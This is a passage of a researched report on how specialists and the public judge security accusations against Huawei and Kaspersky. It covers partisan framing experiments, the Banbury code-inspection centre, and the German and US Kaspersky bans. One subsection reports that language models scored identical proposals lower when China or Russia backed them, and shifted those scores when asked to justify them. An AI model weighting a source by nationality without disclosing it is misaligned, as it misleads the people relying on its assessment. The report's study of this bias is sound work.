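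Participants then rated, on five-point scales, higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial support for US companies in strategic industries. Those who had read the warning supported these policies more, whoever had issued it. The researchers estimated the effect separately for each party, messenger and policy, and none of the 24 estimates was negative, so even a warning from the other party's president did not, on average, reduce support. One strong Democrat wrote that they trusted little from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

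The warning did not measurably reduce hostility between the parties, however, on any of four measures. Nor did it significantly raise the number of people who saw China as a threat, probably because most already did. The political scientist Rachel Myrick ran an earlier version of the experiment in 2019 and found some evidence that crediting a warning to the Trump administration pushed the parties' policy views further apart. The 2023 researchers suggested that the parties had since come to agree about China. A warning that repeats what readers already believe is therefore a weak test of the source discount, and the 2023 result may not hold for an accusation that a particular company's product is dangerous.

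For *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, bin Oslan (2025) ran an experiment on 3,281 US adults in October 2023, crediting a similar warning to a Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning or nonpartisan think tank. The questions concerned restrictions on civil liberties. One was effectively about TikTok, though it did not name the app, and asked how likely participants were to support a politician who wanted to ban certain social media platforms in the interest of national security.

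When the think tank was nonpartisan, Republicans averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale of support for a ban, and Democrats about 4.2. When it leaned Democratic, the Republican average fell to about 4.4, and the gap between the parties was no longer significant. Republicans seem to have discounted the think tank because of its leaning. But their support was no higher when the think tank leaned Republican (about 4.7) than when it was nonpartisan, although loyalty to their own side would predict an increase.

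The other five questions gave no consistent pattern. The analysis contains twelve estimates of whether a think tank's leaning affected Republicans and Democrats differently. Three were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Those three came from three different questions, and none showed people more willing to give up liberties when the think tank was on their own side. Bin Oslan suggests that think tanks may be too weak a cue, since presidents and party leaders arouse much stronger loyalty.

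Both experiments mainly measured what people wanted the government to do, rather than whether they believed the warning. Neither varied the evidence. Each text listed assertions that participants could not check, so the experiments don't show whether an accuser can overcome distrust by disclosing more.

Tran, Diep and Booth (2025), in *National security versus freedom of speech*, studied media framing of a national ban on TikTok. Their 498 participants, none of whom used the app, saw a ban framed as a matter of either national security or free speech. Participants who considered TikTok a threat were more likely to support a ban, but only in the national security condition. Concern about free speech reduced support in every condition. In their written explanations, participants used the language of the frame they had been given.

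The framing seems to have affected which of their concerns people applied to the question, but it is less clear that it changed what they believed about the app. The researchers randomly assigned the frames but not the participants' fears, so the link between fear and support for a ban is only a correlation within each group. That link can also be significant in one group and not in another without differing significantly between them. The study is also limited by its choice of non-users, who lose little from a TikTok ban and so should show the weakest solution aversion. A survey of people who earn their living on the app might give very different results.

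### What carries over to specialists

None of these experiments were designed to test security researchers, engineers or AI researchers. The best available substitute is the research on numeracy, which gives little support to the idea that expertise increases bias and only slight support to the idea that it removes bias. In Stagnaro and colleagues' pooled results, more numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer, but the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers stayed about the same size. Only the results for the gun-control table weakly suggested that numeracy might close the gap.

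Numeracy is also only a small part of what a specialist knows. In the ESP32 dispute, the useful knowledge was how chip makers normally work, which an arithmetic test doesn't measure.

The four-number table most resembles a claim about a flaw, because anyone can work out the correct answer, and specialists have a real advantage in doing so. The 2011 experiment on recognising experts is a better guide to claims about intent that lack published evidence, and its participants divided sharply. Specialists are therefore probably less biased than the public about flaws they can reproduce, but not much less biased about motives they can't examine. This is an extrapolation from experiments in which ordinary Americans read about guns and the climate.

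Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would give engineers a report of the same flaw in the same router and randomly vary three things: the country of the agency that issued it, whether it includes steps for reproducing the flaw, and whether it recommends an update or a ban. Before and after reading it, each engineer would estimate the probability that the flaw exists. If engineers discounted a foreign agency's report just as heavily when it included the steps as when it didn't, that would be evidence of unwarranted dismissal. If their estimates were lower when the report recommended a ban rather than an update, solution aversion would be one possible explanation.

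### Language models as readers

People who work on policy increasingly use language models to summarise and assess reports, so a report may be marked down for its source before a person reads it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, tested four models with the kind of experiment that political scientists use on voters. He asked each model to score two technical proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the named supporter of each proposal changed between versions, and it was the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. In half of the trials, he also asked for a short justification.

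The table gives scores averaged across both proposals, first without a justification and then with one. Scores for the European Union were always within four points of those for the United States.

| Model | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
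| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

When they weren't asked for reasons, the three American models gave much lower scores to proposals with Chinese or Russian support, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave similar scores for all four supporters. When Chupilkin asked for reasons, DeepSeek's score for China fell by 23 points and its score for Russia by 33. Its reasons for marking Russia down included possible "ulterior motives". Loyalty to its maker's country can't explain these drops. Gemini, by contrast, penalized China and Russia less when it had to give reasons. Asking a model to explain itself is a common way to check for bias, but here it changed the scores.

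The effect of a supporter's identity also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet's scores for the customs platform were 8 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, and 1 point lower with Russian support. For cyber incident reporting, these gaps were 19 and 28 points wider. A supporter's identity might reasonably matter most in security, since a hostile government could exploit shared reports. Chupilkin accepts that such judgements can be relevant, but objects that a model may make them without being asked and without disclosing how much weight it gives them.

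The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of proposal and supporter, and newer models have since replaced some of those tested. It also measured approval of policies, and a model might treat a technical finding differently, particularly one with steps to reproduce it. Still, an engineer who asks a model how credible a Chinese agency's report is, and then lowers the model's rating because the agency is Chinese, may be discounting the source twice. Running the same report again with the publisher's name removed, or replaced with an American agency's, would show how much of the discount came from the model.

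## Huawei and the limits of inspecting the code

In November 2010 Huawei and the British government opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where vetted engineers could read the source code of the company's network equipment. This gave a suspicious government unusually deep access to a foreign company's products. The engineers found hundreds of flaws and could explain many of them in detail, but for most of the next decade they could not confirm that the code they were reading was the code running in British networks.

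### Who ran the centre

The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and worked within an annual budget agreed with Huawei, but the British state decided who could work there. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored every employee's security clearance, at the level required for the intelligence services. Clearance typically took six months, and colleagues escorted new recruits until it came through. Three recruits failed in 2017 and one in 2018, and all four had to leave. The centre evaluated 39 products in 2018 and ended the year with 38 staff.

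From 2014 an Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC, supervised the work and reported to the government's National Security Adviser. Three Huawei executives sat on it alongside officials and representatives of the network operators BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but its terms of reference gave GCHQ the final say if members disagreed. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters, and it found no major concerns.

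That audit excluded the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed itself. Outsiders therefore had only the agency's word that the researchers were "world-class". The sceptical blogger behind The Shape of Code had heard that the government struggled to attract good software engineers, who could earn much more in industry. But the researchers' published findings are detailed enough for readers to form their own opinion.

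### Matching the code to the product

A base station runs a binary, a string of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. An inspector who has read the source still has to check that the binary in the network came from it. The usual method is to compile the same source with the same tools and settings and compare the result with the binary that the company shipped. The centre called a successful match binary equivalence and allowed for small differences if Huawei could explain them.

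The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the delivery team had been extracting the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply everything and finished in 2017, three months ahead of the deadline. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the inspectors had been reading incomplete code for about six years.

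Having the complete code did not solve the problem, because Huawei's engineers in China could not reliably reproduce their own binaries. The virtual machines they compiled software on often contained leftover source code from earlier jobs. Some of their tools were long out of support, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. By 2019 the NCSC had concluded that the faults affected all of the company's product lines.

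The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) reported that the centre could repeatably build the software for one piece of broadband equipment from source. A year later, no British operator had been able to install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, but each was a special project for Britain rather than a product of Huawei's normal process.

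Matching the source code to the binary would not have shown that the software was secure or well made, as the HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out in 2019. It would only have confirmed that inspectors were looking at the right code, and they would still have had to find any flaws in it.

The board's confidence fell as these problems came to light. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied with the centre's assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 to 2020 the board offered "only limited assurance".

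### What the inspectors counted

In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The later version was supposed to include the company's improvements. One test covered OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that manufacturers need to keep up to date because it often handles untrusted data from the network. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four releases, and 304 partial copies, from 14 releases. The later version had 6 full copies and 17 partial ones. This was an improvement, but the later version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

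Another test examined how the software copied data in memory. The unsafe versions of the standard copying functions do not check whether the data will fit in its destination, so an attacker who sends an overlong message may be able to overwrite the memory beyond it and take control. Huawei's own rules banned these functions. The centre counted calls to the safe and unsafe versions in the software for a circuit board that communicated directly with the outside world.

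| Type of function | Safe calls | Unsafe calls | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | over 1,400 | over 400 | 22% |
| Formatting text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | 9% |

Some of the code was worse than these figures suggest. The inspectors found lines that gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one. Anyone reading the code would see a call to the safe function, but the compiler would insert the unsafe one, which ignored the size limit. The HCSEC Oversight Board suggested that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

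This is the only evidence of deliberate concealment in the board's published findings from these years, and it suggests that programmers were evading their employer's rules. A spy would gain little from hundreds of unsafe calls that any competent attacker could find. Still, the episode weakens the common defence that Huawei's flaws were all innocent oversights.

The centre normally reported each vulnerability to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was of "national significance", the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details so that British operators could protect themselves first. It did so in 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board did not name the flaw, but the most likely candidate is a set of critical vulnerabilities that the centre found in Huawei's broadband equipment that year, which forced operators to take "extraordinary action". The faulty code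 could be reached through customers' own connections. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities on time, but the fix its engineers wrote included a command that switched off the product's backup protections. To the NCSC's knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

The number of reported vulnerabilities also rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed this to better detection by the centre and a few badly written components, rather than a decline in quality. That reading was fair, and a less careful agency could have presented the increase as proof that Huawei was getting worse.

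In 2020 the NCSC repeated its 2019 view that the Chinese state had not caused the defects, and again stressed that a range of attackers could exploit them. This judgement was narrower than some readers assumed, because it covered only the defects that the centre had found. As long as the binaries did not match the source, neither the centre nor the NCSC could say much about code that Huawei might not have supplied. Li and Soo reported the NCSC's statement accurately in *UK chides Huawei for equipment security flaws, but rules out Chinese state interference*, but their newspaper's headline went further than the agency had.

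### Readings of the 2019 findings

In a statement of 1 April 2019, Huawei (2019) quoted its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, as saying, incorrectly, that the board's report attested that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors". The board had written that known flaws were probably not the Chinese state's doing, and that inspectors could not be sure they had seen the code in use. Guo's point about comparison was stronger. The centre tested only Huawei's products, so its findings could not show whether the company's engineering was worse than its competitors'. He noted that in December 2018 another vendor's equipment had failed, cutting off mobile data for customers of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan.

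The senior American official who spoke of a "bug door" drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. According to CBS News, the official worried that Huawei could hand over source code that did not match its real software and blame any discrepancy on poor engineering. The official also suspected that the most critical findings had been softened because of Huawei's place on the board, and said the company "got to sand the edges off".

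The suspicion about mismatched code is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Huawei's failure to reproduce builds does little to show dishonesty, because a disorganised supplier would also produce binaries that nobody could match to the source. The mess that inspectors found in its build systems suggests disorganisation. The board could also have softened its findings, since it worked by consensus. But GCHQ could have overruled Huawei, and the board published an unsparing account with no confidential annex. Huawei's executives agreed to a text describing "serious and systematic defects" in their company's competence, which was an admission against its interest.

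John Gilmore, a software engineer who had worked on reproducible builds in the 1990s, gave an independent view in a post to a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (Gilmore, 2020). He called the findings "typical industry-wide security issues" and thought it unfair to fault only Huawei for failing to produce matching binaries, because hardly anyone managed it in practice. Even the volunteers trying to do it for the major free operating systems had not fully succeeded with any of them. He considered the inspection arrangement good for both sides, since Britain learned what it was buying and Huawei got expert testing.

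Gilmore distrusted the British instead. He assumed that the centre had probably told only "UK spooks" and their American colleagues about the vulnerabilities, so that they could exploit them. The report he was quoting contradicted this, because it described several hundred vulnerabilities reported to operators and the centre's staff helping Huawei with repairs. But his suspicion had some basis, because seven months later the board disclosed that the centre had withheld details from Huawei in 2019, saying this was to protect British networks.

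Gilmore's account of the flaws fits the published evidence best. The duplicated libraries and unsafe functions look like the work of a company that grew quickly and managed its software badly. Calling the flaws "typical" may be too generous, since no other manufacturer had opened its code to the same scrutiny for comparison.

The American law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) treated the findings as technical support for US officials' concerns, while noting that the British did not blame the Chinese state. American officials had often claimed both that Huawei's products were unsafe and that Huawei had made them unsafe on purpose. The findings support only the first claim.

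### Accusations with less evidence

Other accusations against Huawei gave specialists less to check. In October 2012 the Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives advised American companies not to buy network equipment from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese company. The committee's public case rested largely on the companies' failure to answer questions about their ownership and their links to the Chinese state. It put further material in a classified annex, and it did not publish a backdoor that engineers could examine. Later that month Reuters reported that a White House review had found security weaknesses in Huawei's equipment but no clear evidence that the company had spied. The committee had mainly made an exposure claim, so engineers who dismissed its case for lack of a backdoor did not address its main argument.

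In April 2019, Bloomberg reported, citing internal documents, that Vodafone had found "hidden backdoors" in Huawei equipment in Italy around 2009 to 2011. Vodafone replied that the supposed backdoor was Telnet, an old remote login service that many manufacturers use for diagnosis. It said that nobody could have reached the service from the internet and that Huawei had simply failed to remove it after development.

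Engineers could assess that reply, because leftover Telnet services are common. Vodafone also had an interest in giving it, because it was a large Huawei customer and would have had to pay to replace the equipment. More troubling, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had assured Vodafone it had removed the weakness, but Vodafone's testers then found it still there. A saboteur might behave this way, but the British inspectors kept finding the same problem in other products. In 2018 they found that some serious vulnerabilities they had already reported were still present in new versions.

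In June 2019 the American security firm Finite State published an automated analysis of nearly 10,000 Huawei firmware images, the software packages built into devices. The firm reported that more than half of the devices had at least one "potential backdoor", a category that included built-in passwords and access keys. Huawei disputed the method and objected that Finite State had not checked the results with the company before publishing.

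An automated scan can find a password in a file without showing that anyone could use it on a working device, so Huawei's objection had some merit. But the scan also found outdated components and built-in credentials, as the British inspectors had. Unlike the British work, it included a comparison with American competitors' products, though only for a small part of Huawei's range. The finding deserved to be taken seriously as a claim about flaws, but even the phrase "potential backdoor" invited readers to infer an intent that the scan could not detect.

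### The IEEE and Huawei's reviewers

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, which restricts exports of goods and technical information to named foreign organisations. This created a problem for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York-based professional body with more than 422,000 members worldwide and about 200 journals and other publications. Published research was exempt, but sending an unpublished paper to a Huawei employee for peer review might count as an export.

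The IEEE issued guidance on 22 May, and a week later screenshots of its emails appeared online. In one email, the IEEE told chief editors they could not use "colleagues from Huawei as reviewers or Editors". Huawei's staff could still submit papers and keep their memberships.

Chinese computer scientists reacted within hours. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Scholars Protest as Trade Tensions Spill Into Academia* (2019), Zhang Haixia of Peking University announced that she would leave her IEEE editorial boards until the organisation restored "our common professional integrity". Zhou Zhihua, who led Nanjing University's new artificial intelligence college, called the ban unabashed interference in academic life. Yicai Global's *Leading Chinese Scholars Quit IEEE Board Amid Huawei Review Ban* reported that Liu Yiqun was also leaving an IEEE editorial board, unwilling to stay with an organisation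 that involved itself in politics.

On 30 May the China Computer Federation, a professional society with more than 50,000 members, suspended its cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society. It urged its members not to submit papers to the Communications Society's journals and conferences or review for them. The South China Morning Post's *China computer research body cuts ties with IEEE in protest* reported that the federation's announcement had more than a million views on the social network Weibo. The federation's secretary-general, Du Zide, told a Chinese news outlet that it had repeatedly checked the facts before acting. CGTN's *China Computer Federation to cut ties with division of IEEE* reported his argument that the IEEE's registration in the United States could not justify excluding scholars.

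The IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, also objected, telling a Chinese newspaper that he had not known how the decision was made and that it violated the academic community's "fundamental values".

The IEEE reversed the ban on 2 June, after the US government clarified that the export rules did not cover its publishing work. Its president explained in *A message from the IEEE President* (Moura, 2019) that it had acted quickly to protect volunteers from possible legal penalties. The revised guidance (IEEE, 2019) allowed Huawei's staff to edit and review again, but still warned members that private technical conversations with them might fall under the export rules. In the same week, the industry groups behind Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and SD memory cards quietly restored Huawei's membership, which they had withdrawn after the American restrictions.

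The scientists were protesting a rule that sorted reviewers by employer, not rejecting a security finding, so their protests are not examples of unwarranted dismissal. The IEEE's president-elect agreed with them. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees* reported that the reversal followed a strong backlash, but the official reason was a legal clarification, and the published record does not show how much the protests hastened it. The episode could still affect how Chinese specialists judge later American findings, because for eleven days an international body that many of them had considered neutral applied American policy to peer review.

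### The decision of July 2020

In January 2020 the British government decided that operators could keep using equipment from high-risk suppliers, with restrictions and under a plan the NCSC designed. For Huawei, the plan included the Banbury centre. On 14 July the government banned Huawei from the country's 5G networks and ordered operators to remove the company's 5G equipment by 2027.

The change was a response to new US export rules, not to a newly discovered flaw or backdoor. In May the United States had tightened the rules so that foreign factories using American technology could no longer freely make chips to Huawei's designs. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) explains that the NCSC thought this would affect its own and the centre's ability to provide sufficient assurance for some products, because Huawei would have to redesign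 its equipment around unfamiliar parts. The centre had begun examining products with replaced components in late 2019, and it expected to need more staff time and hardware expertise to reach the same level of confidence.

The NCSC's technical argument was a forecast about future products, not a discovery about existing ones. The Oversight Board, which knew the most about Huawei's code, had no input into the decision. The forecast was plausible because the inspectors had needed years to understand the old products. It was also convenient for a government under American pressure to exclude Huawei. The policy then made the forecast harder to test, since operators would submit fewer new products for evaluation.

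American sanctions had also hampered the inspectors directly. The centre was on the Entity List because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, and this delayed deliveries of testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company that was created only to hold it and was not on the list. American policy had made the risks from Huawei harder for Britain to manage, a year after the US official told CBS News in 2019 that the Americans didn't believe anyone could manage them.

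Meanwhile, some of the evidence on Huawei's existing equipment was improving. During 2020 the company fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, and the centre matched eight more builds to their source code. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had replaced or updated 17% of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, and in 2020 they replaced or updated another 35%. The board still saw "no overall improvement" in software quality. A policy based only on the technical findings would more naturally have excluded the company in 2018 or 2019.

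Other European governments moved more slowly, and mostly on similar grounds of dependence and legal exposure. The European Union declined to impose a blanket ban in March 2019, but in 2020 it recommended that its members restrict high-risk suppliers. Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks that year. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 members had used powers to restrict such suppliers. In July 2024 Germany, one of Huawei's largest European markets, agreed with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages their antennas and transmission lines by the end of 2029. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require high-risk suppliers to be removed from mobile networks across the Union.

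## Kaspersky and bans based on legal exposure

British inspectors spent years examining Huawei's code before their government excluded the company. Governments that restricted Kaspersky, an antivirus company founded in Moscow in 1997, have published no comparable findings about its products. They argued mainly that the Russian state could force the company to use its software against its customers. Specialists could not agree on what would count as evidence of this kind of exposure.

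### What antivirus software can do

A claim of legal exposure is serious only if the product gives its maker real power over customers. A law that compels Russian companies to help the intelligence services could greatly affect users of Russian antivirus software, which needs unusually broad access to a computer to do its job, but it hardly affects people who buy a Russian pocket calculator.

Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because malicious programs could otherwise hide from it. From there it can read every file and stop any other program. It can also send copies of suspicious files it doesn't recognise to the maker's servers. The maker's analysts then write detection rules, known as signatures, which customers' computers download automatically, often several times a day. This traffic is encrypted, so a customer can't easily tell a routine upload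 from a malicious one.

Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who used to work for the NSA, tested how easily someone could use a signature to spy. In an experiment that The New York Times reported in January 2018, he added a rule to the Kaspersky software on his own computer to look for "TS/SCI", a marking on top secret American documents. He then typed the marking into a passage from Winnie-the-Pooh. As soon as he saved the file, the software flagged and quarantined it.

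Kaspersky replied that it could not secretly send a rule to one customer, because all users receive the same rules and each update is digitally signed. But the signature only stops outsiders from forging updates, because Kaspersky holds the key. A rule sent to everyone could also pick out documents that only a few people have. Wardle's test showed what the software could do, but it was not evidence that anyone at Kaspersky had done it. Rival products work in much the same way.

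### The 2017 directive and the NSA files

On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to find any Kaspersky products on their networks within 30 days and to start removing them after 90 days. It cited the access that antivirus software has to computers, ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the intelligence services compel Kaspersky to help them. In December Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government. Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in November 2018. It held that Congress had acted to protect government networks, and it did not have to decide whether Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

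Newspapers then reported something closer to misconduct. On 5 October 2017 The Wall Street Journal wrote that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen NSA files from a contractor's home computer, apparently after finding them through his Kaspersky software. Five days later The New York Times reported that the Americans had learned of such searches from Israeli intelligence officers, who had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to look for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, but Kaspersky had announced in 2015 that a sophisticated attacker had entered its network, which gave some support to the account of the break-in.

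The company published its own account that autumn. It said that in 2014 its software had detected hacking tools on a computer near Baltimore. The tools belonged to the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for a team that most specialists took to be part of the NSA. The user had switched off the antivirus to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which came with a backdoor. When he switched it back on, the software found an archive containing more of the tools and uploaded it, as it would any suspicious file. An analyst saw source code and documents with classification markings and told Eugene Kaspersky, the chief executive, who ordered him to delete them. The company said it had shared the files with nobody, and that other hackers could have used the backdoor to get into the computer.

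Kaspersky admitted, against its interest, that its software had copied secret American files from a private computer to the company's systems. No public evidence shows whether Russian intelligence obtained the files from Kaspersky, by spying on Kaspersky, or through pirated software on the computer. Reporters identified the computer's owner as Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee who pleaded guilty to keeping classified material at home and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison. The Justice Department did not mention Kaspersky when it announced his plea. The episode supports the exposure claim even if the company's account is true, because the software would then have collected the files without any malicious instruction.

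In June 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution that cited Kaspersky as an example of software "confirmed as malicious". Nobody had publicly confirmed this, and in 2019 the European Commission told a member of the Parliament that it had no evidence of problems with Kaspersky's products.

### The Commerce Department's reasoning

In June 2024 the US government extended its ban to private customers. The *Final Determination* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped new sales on 20 July and software updates on 29 September. The Commerce Department began its review after a referral from the Justice Department in 2021. It described its evidence as material from Kaspersky, public sources and unclassified information from other agencies, so readers could follow the argument without trusting secret intelligence. However, its detailed answers to Kaspersky's objections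 are in a confidential appendix.

Officials asked whether someone could use the software "strategically to cause harm to the United States", not how well it catches viruses. They first considered jurisdiction. A Russian company holds Kaspersky's intellectual property, much of the development takes place in Russia, and Kaspersky's founder, who is also majority owner and chief executive, lives there. Russian law requires such companies to help the Federal Security Service (FSB), and the Department noted that Kaspersky had not disputed this in its replies.

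The Department then described what the FSB could gain from a cooperative or coerced Kaspersky. Engineers could send customers malicious software in an update, reroute their data to Russia, or delay new signatures for chosen customers so that a known virus would get through. Kaspersky could also help government hackers without changing its code, by telling them which of the many computers it scans run vulnerable programs.

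Kaspersky proposed technical safeguards and changes to its American staffing and operations. The Department answered that new American staff would not cut the technical link to colleagues in Russia. Kaspersky also argued that employees in Russia could see only data that did not identify anyone. Officials replied that the company's leaders could change that policy at will, and that the licence agreement allowed the software to collect device identifiers and location information.

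The reasoning has gaps. Officials gave no estimate of how likely Russia was to use Kaspersky in this way, and their public text gives no example of it having done so. They also objected that none of the proposed measures was "completely effective", a standard no software maker could meet. But they consistently treated access to users' computers as the danger, so they still let Kaspersky sell Americans threat reports, training and advice that were purely informational or educational.

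Kaspersky had earlier questioned the legal premise. It commissioned an opinion from Kaj Hobér, a law professor at Uppsala University, who concluded that the Russian surveillance laws cited by its critics did not give the company the same duties as telecoms companies. He may have read the statutes correctly, but that offers limited reassurance if the courts cannot restrain the security services. In December 2016 Russian authorities arrested Ruslan Stoyanov, who led Kaspersky's computer crime investigations, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to 14 years for treason. Prosecutors reportedly accused him of passing information to Americans, so the case hardly suggests that Kaspersky's staff willingly served the state, but it does show how much pressure the state can put on them.

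### The German warning

In October 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) responded to the NSA story by saying it had no evidence against Kaspersky and did not plan to issue a warning. On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it advised users to replace the company's antivirus software.

BSI's *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022) warns against Kaspersky's antivirus software without naming a flaw in it. BSI explained that customers have to trust the maker of any antivirus software, because the software has extensive system rights and must keep a permanent, encrypted connection to the maker's servers that customers cannot check. It warned that a Russian maker might attack its customers, be forced to attack them, or be hacked and have its software used against them without its knowledge. BSI thought state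 bodies and critical infrastructure were most at risk, and private users probably least. In its published FAQ, BSI told companies to replace the software rather than just turn it off, and stressed that Germany had not banned it.

The same day, Kaspersky (2022) replied that BSI had made the decision on political grounds, without a technical assessment of Kaspersky's products. The company applied for an injunction, which the administrative court in Cologne refused on 1 April. The higher administrative court in Münster dismissed its appeal on 28 April. The law allowed BSI to warn about "security gaps", and the judges read the term broadly enough to include antivirus software from a company that users had reason to distrust, even if nobody had found a mistake in the code.

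Both rulings came in urgent proceedings, so neither is a final judgement on the warning. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear Kaspersky's complaint in June 2022 because, according to its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022), the company first had to take its main case through the ordinary courts. Kaspersky later presented this as a finding that the warning's legality was unclear. According to heise online's *Kaspersky* (2026), the company had still not started a main case four years after the warning.

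Other German disputes involved the same distinction between flaws and exposure. According to Haar, in *Ruling*, a Munich court rejected a customer's claim for compensation because a warning about possible misuse for espionage did not make the software defective. Kaspersky has also lobbied to limit BSI's warnings to weaknesses that a software update can fix, according to its entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024). The change would rule out warnings based on exposure, since no update can move a company out of Russia's reach.

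### What the internal documents revealed

The Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine Der Spiegel used freedom of information law to obtain about 370 pages of BSI's internal records. Günter Born, a German IT blogger, summarised their reporting in BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software*. BSI's staff began discussing the software barely a week after the invasion. Kaspersky, whose customers were asking what to do, then wrote to BSI asking for its backing. BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, told colleagues not to answer. The interior ministry, which supervises BSI, became involved and probably pushed for a warning.

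On 14 March BSI gave Kaspersky three hours to comment on the draft and, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Research*, sent the request to two shared mailboxes. Kaspersky missed the deadline. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law in Bremen who reviewed the documents for the journalists, concluded that officials had decided on the result first and then looked for reasons. He saw this as a breach of BSI's legal duty to base its work on scientific and technical findings.

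Born agreed that the decision was partly political but considered it justified, and he thought it naive to have expected a purely technical one. According to heise online, nobody has substantiated the suspicion that BSI acted for political rather than technical reasons, and some critics thought the agency had waited too long. The released file cannot settle the matter because BSI removed or blacked out classified material, including information about intelligence operations, according to its reply to another applicant (BSI, 2022).

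The documents are better evidence that BSI's procedure was poor than that its conclusion was wrong. Even if officials would have issued the warning whatever they found, BSI's argument rested mostly on the software's privileges, the company's base in Moscow and the war, all of which readers could check for themselves. Doubts about BSI as a source apply mainly to its judgement of how likely Russia was to exploit Kaspersky. The war had plainly made that more likely than in 2017, although the software worked in much the same way.

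Kipker would have preferred a general warning about Russian products. That would have been fairer to Kaspersky, but it would also have covered software with far fewer privileges. His criticism is strongest regarding other Russian software with similar access, since BSI's reasoning applied to that as well.

### Proof of abuse or capacity for abuse

Some specialists judged the accusations by the evidence of past abuse. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier noted in October 2017 that The Wall Street Journal's article cited only unnamed sources and gave no evidence, though he doubted that Kaspersky could survive it. Robert Graham of Errata Security criticised newspapers for passing on anonymous officials' claims. But he believed that Kaspersky worked with Russian intelligence because people in government had told him specific stories, which he would not repeat, so his readers could not check them.

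Eugene Kaspersky defended the company before the directive in *Keeping Cybersecurity Separate from Geopolitics* (2017). He argued that its business depended on trust and that outside researchers, some paid through a public reward scheme for finding bugs, would have exposed anything suspicious. He also offered the US government the source code. The threat of lost business gives a company good reason not to volunteer as a spy, but it protects less well against an order the company can't refuse. Researchers are also much more likely to find a permanent backdoor than a malicious update that reaches a few customers for an hour. The argument weakened further in March 2022, when HackerOne, the American platform hosting the reward scheme, suspended it.

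Others thought proof of past abuse was the wrong test. Blake Darché, a former NSA hacker, told The New York Times in 2017 that antivirus was "the ultimate back door". A government planning sabotage would want to save such access for a crisis, so customers who waited for proof would get it only after the damage. Schönbohm reasoned the same way about the war. B2B Cyber Security's *BSI erneuert Warnung gegen Kaspersky auf Cybersicherheits-Konferenz* quoted him as calling it "negligent" to use Kaspersky in critical infrastructure.

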